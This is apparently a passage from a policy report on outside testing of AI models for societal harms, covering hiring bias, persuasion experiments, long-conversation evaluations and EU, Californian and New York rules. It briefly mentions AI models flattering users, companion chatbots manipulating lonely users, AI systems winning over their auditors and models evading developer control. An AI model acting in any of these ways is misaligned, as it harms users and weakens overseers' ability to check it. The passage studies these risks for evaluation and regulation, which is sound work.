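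An employer with many vacancies sets the cut-off at the higher-scoring group's average. In that group 50% of applicants pass, compared with 42% in the other, so the ratio between the pass rates is 0.84. Another employer has few vacancies and sets the cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above that average. The pass rates are then 6.7% and 4.5%, and the ratio is 0.67.

US agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline in 1978. Under it, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group whatever the employer intended. The guideline is a rule of thumb, not a definition of illegal discrimination. The same model meets it at the first employer but not at the second.

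The general relationship is simple. Let Q(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies above z, let d be the gap between the groups' averages, and let c be the employer's cut-off, measured from the higher group's average. Both d and c are in standard deviations. Then:

Ratio of pass rates = Q(c + d) / Q(c)

An evaluator can estimate the gap between two groups' average scores (d) before release, but only the employer knows the passing cutoff (c). With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the lower group's pass rate is 0.8 of the higher group's, the minimum under the guideline, when the employer passes about 36% of the higher group. An employer that passes a smaller share will fall short of the guideline.

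The result also depends on how the evaluator compares the groups. The pass rates differ by 8 percentage points at the first employer and 2 at the second, so an evaluator who compares differences would call the second employer fairer. One who compares ratios would call the first fairer, and testing the model more thoroughly wouldn't settle the disagreement.

A test of the model can still be very informative. If the developer retrained it and cut the gap from 0.2 to 0.05, the ratio at the choosier employer would rise from 0.67 to 0.91. The developer could publish the gap for several kinds of job, and each employer could then estimate the ratio at its own cut-off.

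An evaluator can also separate the model's bias from existing differences between applicants by giving the model pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Any consistent gap in the results must then come from the name. An employer can't do this with its ordinary records. If one group of applicants has less experience, perhaps because of earlier discrimination, that group's pass rate will reflect both the difference in experience and the model's bias.

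The most practical advantage of testing a model before release is sample size. By the usual statistical standards, an evaluator would need about 400 applications from each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 in the scores, and fewer if she used matched pairs. The choosier employer, looking only at who passed, would need about 1,700 from each group. A firm that gets 200 applications a year might use a biased model for a decade without any clear sign of it in its own figures. Audits of individual employers alone would therefore miss bias at many firms like this one.

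But a test before release would not replace those audits. A hiring tool may use the model to summarise applications instead of scoring them, and a manager may read only the top ten. A model could also favour one group for nursing jobs and the other for engineering, so that the gaps cancel out and the average looks fair. According to Yu and colleagues, bias benchmarks often just label each answer biased or unbiased. Those labels don't show how large a bias is or how much it depends on context, and an employer would need to know both.

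### OpenAI's changing treatment of persuasion

In The Future of Being Human, Maynard traces how OpenAI's treatment of persuasion has changed. OpenAI's first safety framework, in December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI graded each from low to critical. Persuasion meant using models to convince people to change their beliefs.

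In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The company had rewritten the framework to cover only severe harms, meaning those that kill or badly injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and it said persuasion didn't fit. It would instead address persuasion through its rules for users and by investigating misuse. Those measures may have been effective, but OpenAI published no thresholds for them and didn't commit in advance to any response, so outsiders had little basis for holding the company to account.

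The subject came back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with Californian law and the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to consider manipulation. It defines the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples include influence operations and election interference. The definition might also cover a companion chatbot that plays on one user's loneliness, but all the examples are organised campaigns.

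OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and says the risks may be best handled by measures such as monitoring after release rather than by testing a model beforehand. But OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and still published them, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why manipulation has none.

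OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring. No test of a model can show whether a request for a persuasive letter will come from a tenants' union or from a foreign government pretending to be one. After release, the company can look for 500 accounts that all send variations of the same letter.

The same is true of hacking, though. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or from a thief. OpenAI still tests how well its models can find flaws, because a more capable model needs closer monitoring. Measuring how persuasive a model is can likewise be useful, even if its use also needs to be monitored.

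### What experiments on persuasion can measure

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured the persuasiveness of AI models in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

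The AI models moved opinion about 13 points further than the control chat, compared with 4.7 points for randomly chosen people, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 7.2 for 87 of the best performers in an online persuasion tournament. The strongest human group in this comparison, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points. The debaters chose the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned more the better they did against AI.

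The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise for eight hours with a tool that showed them what an AI model would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still finished about 4 points behind the AI models. They matched the models only when the researchers slowed the models to human writing speed and cut the models' messages from nearly 300 words to about 50.

With this limit, the models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

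In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6p compared with the control chat. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by 21.3p.

These results strongly suggest that persuasion is specific enough to measure. The margin of error on most comparisons was about 1.5 points, and the method could be used before a model is released. Testing a new model might also be fairly cheap, because an evaluator could compare it with the human results that Hackenburg and colleagues have collected. They paid participants about £12 an hour. If each session took half an hour, 1,000 conversations would cost about £6,000 in participants' pay.

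The method could also be used to set a threshold for persuasion. One of OpenAI's tiers for weapons depends on how much more a model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021 did. A similar tier for persuasion might cover models that change more minds than elite debaters do. The models in these experiments, taken together, would already have reached it.

But a persuasive model isn't necessarily manipulative, and convincing people to support a children's charity may do no harm. An evaluator would also have to look at how the model persuades, for example by counting false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with automated fact-checking and found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others far less.

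The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. One conversation seems to have little lasting influence, so the danger to an election would depend on how often people talk to such a system, who controls it, and whether the other side has one too. OpenAI is right that nobody can learn this from a test before release, but it has less justification for publishing no tiers for persuasive ability itself.

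Five of the paper's eight authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which supported the research. The institute gave up its work on bias, but it has still tested one societal harm, persuasion, in great detail. However, persuasion is also a security problem. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams, disinformation, and AI systems that might win over the people auditing them. Their work is therefore weak evidence that the institute would test for a harm unrelated to security, such as unfair career advice.

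The institute's policy also prevents the researchers from sharing most of the transcripts, because they contain personal data and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. The argument for keeping weapons tests secret therefore also applies to some tests for societal harms.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests persuasion without human participants. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, had models try to change the opinions of other models. They treat persuasion as a frontier risk alongside cyberattack and self-replication, and report that recent reasoning models are much better at it than earlier generations.

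An evaluator who has only a few days with a model could run a test like this on every version. But a change in a language model's answer doesn't show that a voter would change her mind. The method is probably most useful for deciding when an experiment with people is worth the time and money.

### Conversations that go wrong slowly

Hackenburg and colleagues could compare people's opinions before and after a quarter of an hour, but harm to someone who confides in a chatbot may take much longer to appear. In *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argues that many tests of a model's tendency to contribute to harm, rather than what it can do, are too short.

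Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

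This is a sensible rule, but it makes the result depend on the length of the conversation. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a bad reply at each turn, whatever came before:

Chance of failure in n turns = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of failing at each turn, independent of the other turns, it will fail at least once in 5% of five-turn conversations and 39% of fifty-turn conversations. Two evaluators could therefore report very different failure rates for the same model and both be right. In practice, the chance of failure at each turn may also rise as the conversation continues, as Common Sense Media's tests suggested. Evaluators should therefore report how long their conversations were and at which turn the failures happened.

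Evaluators also have to decide what a good reply is. A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well on a test that counted refusals as good replies. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's objection that with a user in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Anthropic wants evaluators to count both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, and to work with specialists, such as psychologists, who know what a helpful answer looks like.

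Grading thousands of long conversations by hand would take too long, so evaluators often use another model as the judge. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that such judges may favour longer answers or models from their own developer. A judge may also pass an answer because it contains a warning, even if it also gives dangerous advice. This could be a serious fault in tests for emotional harm, because a chatbot can recommend a therapist in one sentence and encourage a delusion in the next. Anthropic's remedy is to check the judge's grades against those of human experts.

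Simulated users may expose harmful behavior that nobody expected, which is an advantage over fixed questions. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 cover only known risks, typically with fixed prompts, and only two are designed to find entirely unforeseen ones.

Developers already run some such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on Claude Opus 4.6, includes evaluations of user wellbeing that cover child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders. In these areas, a specialist can usually tell from one conversation whether the chatbot behaved badly.

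Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, is also fairly easy to test for before release. An evaluator can ask the model for its opinion of a short story, saying in half the conversations that the user wrote it and in the other half that a stranger did. If the model praises the story more when told the user wrote it, it is flattering the user. She can run the same comparison with a false belief, and check whether the model drops a correct answer after the user objects several times.

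Emotional dependence is much harder to measure before release because it is a change in a person. A model playing a lonely user can say that it has stopped seeing friends, but no person's behavior has changed. By the time researchers have followed real people for long enough to observe dependence, the developer may have replaced the model. It might also be unethical to recruit isolated people to try an untested companion.

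Medicine has partly solved a similar problem. Doctors can test whether a new drug lowers blood pressure in a few months, instead of waiting years to count strokes, because long studies have already linked high blood pressure to strokes. Researchers could likewise follow users of released chatbots to find out which chatbot behaviors, such as constant flattery or discouraging people from saying goodbye, come before dependence. Evaluators could then test new models for those behaviors before release. The link might not hold for every new product, just as some drugs improve a measurement without improving patients' health. But studies of released chatbots would still make pre-release tests more informative.

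Those studies need funding, and in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic announces $5 million in grants for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. It asks applicants to state exactly what they are measuring, what counts as a failure and why it matters. Researchers studying dependence this way will also need users who agree to take part, and preferably records of their chatbot use.

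### Work and public information

A model can pass every test and still harm public information. If chatbots draw readers away from newspapers, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, a local newspaper may have to lay off its council reporter even if the chatbots summarise every article accurately. An evaluator with unlimited access to the model would find no bad answers, because the harm comes from the number of people who stop reading the newspaper.

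Harm to information is an effect on a population. One person's switch from a newspaper to a chatbot makes almost no difference to the newspaper, and that person may even be better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and others in *PNAS Nexus*, which found that conversational AI increases people's political knowledge as effectively as their own internet searches do. But an experiment like this compares what individuals learn, and isn't designed to show what happens to the supply of reporting when millions of people stop visiting news sites.

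Errors also matter more when many people see the same ones. When local websites make different mistakes about an election, readers can compare the sites, but if most readers ask one chatbot instead, they all see the same mistake. An evaluator could find that mistake before release, but to estimate its harm would have to guess how many people would ask the question and how many would check the answer elsewhere.

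To measure how chatbots affect visits to news sites, outsiders would need usage data on how many people ask chatbots about news, which subjects they ask about, and how often they follow a link to the source. They could compare the data with visits to those sites before and after a chatbot added a new feature. Outsiders can measure some of what AI adds to public debate without developers' help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies to support their claim that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Researchers can collect public posts and estimate how many are machine-written, though this doesn't show who read them or whether they misled anyone.

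AI's effects on work present much the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment is a good example of what a test can show about a job, though they designed it to study persuasion. One model raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers paid £140 an hour. The researchers suggest that companies and political campaigns could use AI to replace professional persuaders in text-based campaigns, not just assist them.

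The experiment used text messages between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may do better face to face, so it doesn't show that canvassers will lose their jobs. The same model ability could also have very different effects on employment. A charity might dismiss its canvassers, or it might use the extra money to hire more people for its other work. Donors might stop replying once every charity sends them fluent messages.

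To estimate AI's effect on jobs, a labour economist might compare firms that adopted it with similar firms that didn't. If the adopters cut their canvassing staff by 6% and the others by 4%, her first estimate of the effect would be 2 percentage points. She would then have to check whether the adopters were already struggling, since a firm in trouble might both buy AI and lay people off. She would need payroll records and some way of knowing which firms used AI and for what, and early access to the model would provide neither.

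It would still give her the kind of early warning that Barnett and Thiergart describe. After release, the developer's records could show which tasks people give the model. But a developer sees only its own product and has no such records for models that people download and run on their own computers. Employers' and newspapers' records would be just as important, and an evaluator's agreement with an AI company wouldn't cover them.

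For each harm, the table lists what outsiders could test before release, what they could learn only afterwards, and the access they would need.

| Harm | Before release | Only afterwards | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Gaps in scores or advice between people who are otherwise identical | Pass rates at a particular employer's cut-off; the effect of human reviewers | The unreleased model, then the employer's records |
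| Manipulation | How far the model changes opinions, and how many of its claims are false | Who uses it to persuade whom, how often, and how long the effect lasts | The unreleased model and volunteers, then records of use and misuse |
| Harm in long conversations | Bad replies to simulated users; flattery | Emotional dependence, and how many users it affects | The unreleased model with and without filters, then consenting users and their conversations |
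| Harm to work | Which tasks the model can do | Changes in jobs and pay | The unreleased model, then usage data by task and payroll records |
| Harm to public information | Accuracy, and whether answers link to sources | Lost readers and income for news sites; how far errors spread | The unreleased model, then usage data and news sites' traffic |

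## How laws and codes define what outsiders must test

Developers control most of the access that such tests need, so outsiders often get it only if a law or an agreement requires the developer to grant it. The European Union's AI Act could support tests for societal harms, because it requires makers of the most capable models to assess risks to fundamental rights. But the code of practice that turned the Act into detailed instructions requires companies to assess only four severe risks, and leaves them to decide whether to add discrimination.

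### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of part of the EU AI Act, sets out the main duty of companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods and document their attempts to make them misbehave. The Act does not require outsiders to do this work. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, allows internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

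The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

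A risk can qualify without reaching a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, and the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists harmful bias and discrimination among its examples, along with disinformation, loss of privacy and models that copy themselves. The recital gives reason to expect companies to test for discrimination, but the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities makes this much less certain, because much weaker models discriminate too.

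### How discrimination moved to the second list

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office picked independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it, and around 1,000 participants took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The drafters came from both sides of the dispute. The vice-chairs of the governance group included Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, and Anka Reuel, first author of the study that measured how rarely developers report on social impacts.

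The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation, complained that the first draft of the code listed bias and discrimination last among its risks and treated them quite narrowly, despite extensive research on bias in existing models (CDT, 2024). It also wanted the code to cover invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content.

Discrimination was at least on the compulsory list at that stage. It was removed from that list in the third draft, in March 2025, according to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). Two of the three took part in the drafting, and Laura Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer.

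The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required every signatory to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A second list of risks, "for potential consideration", included discrimination, privacy, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, and harm to democratic processes and the environment. A signatory had to assess one of these only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

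The drafters gave two reasons. They said they had narrowed the compulsory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities because the Act's definition requires it. They also said that some of the risks they removed were serious but could be dealt with better under other parts of the AI Act and under EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. They thus used the argument for leaving societal harms to other regimes as a reason to drop them from the compulsory list.

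Suppose a company's newest model can help an untrained person make a virus, but its model from two years ago couldn't. That risk is specific to advanced capabilities. If both models give poorer teenagers less ambitious career advice, that risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, however many teenagers ask for advice. OpenAI and Meta apply a similar condition in their frameworks when they ask whether a risk is "net new". On this reading, discrimination can fall outside the compulsory tests because older models also pose that risk, even if it is very harmful.

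### Objections to the third draft

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the drafters had read the law too narrowly. The rules on systemic risk already apply only to models that pass a technical threshold. Under the draft, each risk also had to come specifically from the model's most advanced abilities. A company could therefore exclude a harm that its model spread to millions of people because a weaker model might have caused it too. CDT wanted companies to consider the scale of a model's impact as well as its new capabilities.

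Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors report that the Act's chief negotiators agreed, and wrote to the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, that such risks can result simply from the large-scale adoption of AI models. The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators intended, but a court would start from the words they enacted. The definition gives reach as one reason why an impact may be significant, but it first requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. That requirement seems to apply whatever makes the impact significant, which favours the drafters. The recital favours CDT, since legislators are unlikely to have given discrimination as an example if it could never qualify.

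The two can be reconciled if some discrimination is specific to advanced models and some isn't. CDT cited research that supports this, which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even though they understand the dialect better. If that finding is right, making a model more capable can make one form of bias worse, and that bias would belong in the code under the drafters' own test.

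But researchers found this effect only by comparing models of different sizes. A company that decides in advance that discrimination is unrelated to its newest model's abilities, and so doesn't test for it, may never find out that it was wrong. I think this is the weakest point in the drafters' position.

The draft also made it harder for other companies to find the fault. CDT pointed out that a developer had to document its measures for detecting identifiable biases, but did not have to share them with the companies that build products on its model. A small firm selling a hiring tool would have to look for bias in a model it could not inspect.

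In its response to the draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to their own safety standards instead of relying on checks of each vehicle that contains one. The comparison suits a tendency that every product inherits from the model much better than it suits a fault that appears only in one employer's hiring procedure.

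### The joint letter and outside assessors

Soon afterwards, CDT's European office, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and others sent Virkkunen a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They objected that the draft replaced a duty to investigate risks with an optional process in which companies selected the risks.

This choice would also determine what outsiders tested. The third draft strengthened the requirement for independent external assessment, which CDT welcomed. But both CDT and the joint letter warned that assessors would only have to examine the risks the company had identified. If a company left discrimination off its list, an assessor could meet every requirement of the code without testing for it or questioning why it was missing.

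The letter also responded to the argument that the code should build on safety frameworks many companies already used, to make compliance easy. It said that only one of the industry frameworks the drafters cited set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. A code that took its list of risks from those frameworks would leave out the same risks. The drafters did, however, require companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which most of the company frameworks that Maynard compared had left out.

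Some critics suspected commercial pressure. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors describe a workshop at which a participant said requirements on AI companies needed to be reduced so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. One remark by an unnamed participant can't establish why the drafters changed the list, and the legal reason they gave should be judged on its merits.

Both sides also appealed to international practice, which the drafters must take into account under the Act. The critics pointed to the Hiroshima code of conduct, an international code under which developers of advanced AI should attend to harmful bias and discrimination. The drafters could point to company frameworks and government testing institutes, which focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

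### What the final code requires

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. The same four risks remain compulsory, but the drafters changed what companies must do about the others.

A signatory must now list the risks its model could pose that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and sexual images made without consent. It must also consider research, past incidents and information about similar models. It then analyses each risk's characteristics and decides which risks are systemic. The code has dropped the label "for potential consideration", and a company can no longer follow it without considering societal harms at all.

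A provider can still consider discrimination and decide that it isn't a systemic risk. The final code still requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and calls this an essential characteristic. Growing with the model's reach is only a "contributing" characteristic, which counts in favour of including a risk but can't replace an essential one. The third draft's list of characteristics did not mention reach, so the final code moved slightly towards the critics' position.

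The chairs of this chapter kept their narrow reading in a statement published with the code. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

For every risk it identifies as systemic, a company must describe how the harm might happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must also define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so the code calls for tiers for it, but OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out none. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it published, since signatories must show the office an unredacted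 version.

Independent outsiders must also test the model for each systemic risk, so the duty can extend beyond the four risks. If a company accepted that its model posed a systemic risk of discrimination, it would have to bring in qualified outsiders to test for it, unless one of two exceptions applied.

A company can skip outside testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed for the same risk. The new model must score no higher on tests of ability, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not know of any change in the model's behaviour that would materially raise the risk. This exemption is sensible for weapons, where a less capable model is usually less dangerous. It is riskier for discrimination or flattery, because retraining can change how a model treats people without making it more capable. A company that doesn't know of such a change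 may skip the outside test that might have revealed it.

The other exception applies when the company can't find qualified evaluators. It must search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it finds none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and secure ways of handling information. Several organisations can meet these conditions for cyberattack risks. If Scorah and Petras are right that the accountability field is fragmented and short of money, a company might have more trouble finding a qualified evaluator for discrimination.

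The code sets generous terms for testers who do qualify. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, whereas some evaluators now get only a few days. It also says testers should get, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chain of thought, and information about its training data and earlier results.

Outsiders also gain rights after a model is released. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that researchers have asked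 for.

But the access is for studying the systemic risks that the company has identified, so someone studying unfair career advice would have a strong claim to it only if the company had listed discrimination among those risks. The company can also withhold access under the exception for similar or safer models.

### Manipulation under the code

Testing for harmful manipulation is compulsory, so its definition determines how much of this societal harm outsiders must test for. The drafters changed this definition too. The third draft covered distorting people's behaviour in ways that led them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made and were reasonably likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. It mentioned large-scale fraud, and it applied regardless of what the company offering the product intended.

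The final definition covers the "strategic distortion" of what large populations, or people who make high-stakes decisions, do or believe. It gives special attention to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. An election campaign run through thousands of false accounts clearly fits the definition.

A companion chatbot that discourages lonely users from logging off is a less certain case. Under the third draft, a company would have asked whether the chatbot changed people's decisions and harmed many of them. Under the final code, the company could argue that nobody was targeting a population and that the behaviour was a by-product of training the model to please. An evaluator could answer that a product used by millions does target a large population, and that users can't tell what the model has learned to do. The code supports the evaluator by listing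 a model's tendency to manipulate as a possible source of risk. Even if the company won that argument, it would still have to consider whether the chatbot might harm public mental health.

### The Commission's own testers

The AI Office can also test models itself. If it finds serious problems, the Commission can require a company to reduce the risk or restrict the model. In spring 2025 the Office sought contractors to help. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divided the work into six lots. Four matched the code's compulsory risks, the fifth covered "sociotechnical risks", and the sixth was for software to test AI agents. The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

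"Sociotechnical" usually describes risks that arise from how people and institutions use a technology, so discrimination and similar harms fit naturally in the fifth lot. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the tender on 2 May, less than two months after the third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list. The Commission was evidently preparing to assess risks that the code would not require every company to test for.

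The contractors on each risk lot hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might happen and what thresholds to set. They develop tests that stay private to the Commission, adapt public ones, and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. They may also carry out complex evaluations on request and brief the office on new developments. Developers can't train their models to pass a private test, as they could with a public benchmark, because they haven't seen the questions.

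In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the non-profit research group FAR.AI announced that it would lead the part of this work on weapons and help test for harmful manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced its own part, a project on sociotechnical risk modelling and evaluation, in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (February 2026).

These contractors work for the regulator, so a developer can't keep a harm out of their tests by leaving it off its own list. That makes the fifth lot the clearest exception in European policy to the critics' complaint, though a small one. If the Commission had divided the money equally, each lot would have received about €1.5 million, not much more than Brundage and colleagues' minimum estimate for one level 2 audit of one company.

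### The single incident in California's law

American legislators have relied more on minimum levels of harm. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident".

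The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Suppose phone companies use a frontier model to prepare bills, and a fault in it overcharges ten million customers by $200 each over two years. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion floor. If a court treated each customer's loss as a separate incident, each incident would cost $200. If it treated each month's bills as one incident, each would cost about $83 million, a twelfth of the floor. The loss would pass the floor only if the court treated the fault, or most of its effects, as a single incident.

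Even then, the law would probably not cover it, because overcharging by mistake isn't theft and the model has neither attacked a computer system nor escaped anyone's control. The law might cover it if the model had lied to customers to get their money while nobody supervised it, because the law includes theft by false pretence. Lowering the floor to $1 million would bring in smaller thefts and cyberattacks, but would not help most victims of a biased or faulty model.

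The European definition would probably exclude the billing fault for another reason. A much weaker model could make the same mistake, so the risk doesn't seem specific to high-impact capabilities. Otherwise the fault might qualify, because ten million customers may well be enough for a significant impact and the definition doesn't require a single incident.

SB 53 does not require outside testing, even of catastrophic risks. Large developers must explain in a published framework how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The disclosures would at least let customers and journalists compare companies.

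### New York and proposals for auditors

New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, set a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Critics attacked this threshold in the state senate. The act likewise covered only harm from weapons or from conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human committed it, so biased tenant screening would usually have been outside its scope, whatever the total loss. Legislators have since amended the act, bringing it closer to California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

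| Text | Severity floor | Harms covered | Outside review | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No figure; the impact must be "significant" | Four compulsory risks, and any others the company identifies as systemic | Required for each identified risk, with exceptions, if the company signs | The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Help with weapons; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evading control | Not required; companies disclose what use they make of it | 1 January 2026 |
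| New York's RAISE Act (2025 version) | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Weapons; crimes without meaningful human intervention | Not required | 1 January 2027, as amended |

Two Californian bills dealt with AI auditors. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have the state enrol auditors and hold them to rules on independence. This would make audits more trustworthy but would not oblige frontier developers to commission them. SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify developers and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The risks tested would depend heavily on the certifying body's standards. Developers could have a reason to accept tests for discrimination if the standards included it. But standards limited to severe dangers might shield a developer from lawsuits over harms that nobody had examined.

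The White House has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor of internal controls checks whether a company's procedures work as the company claims. If the company has no procedure for finding bias, the auditor may have nothing to check.

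## Whether the other regimes carry out the testing

When the drafters of the EU code took discrimination off its compulsory list, they argued partly that other laws could deal with it better. The British government gave a similar reason in February 2025 for removing bias from its AI institute's remit. Regulators in Britain, the EU and the United States have won some changes to AI products, but they have seldom tested the underlying models or required independent tests of them.

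### Bias in Britain after the institute dropped it

Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted by LBC, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. He feared that harms the government had promised to tackle through it would now go unaddressed, and said it was unclear whether any plan for them remained. Fortune (2025) asked the government who might monitor bias instead, but had received no answer by publication.

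In his letter to the committee chair ten days after the announcement, Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, and through its work on AI assurance. Assurance firms check AI systems for the companies that make or use them. The government wants to encourage this market, but companies don't have to hire an assurance firm.

The Challenge was nearly over when Kyle wrote. It ended in March 2025, and his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published the results that December. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the Challenge provided just over £465,000 for four projects. That total is close to what Brundage and colleagues estimate one limited audit of one company would cost. The Open University, one of the winners, says there were 75 applications.

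The recruitment project is the closest the Challenge comes to an outside test of general-purpose models. Coefficient Systems, a technology company, worked with Bays Consulting to test how nine language models ranked job applicants. For each of four jobs, the team generated eight CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. It then asked each model to rank them, and repeated this 200 times per job.

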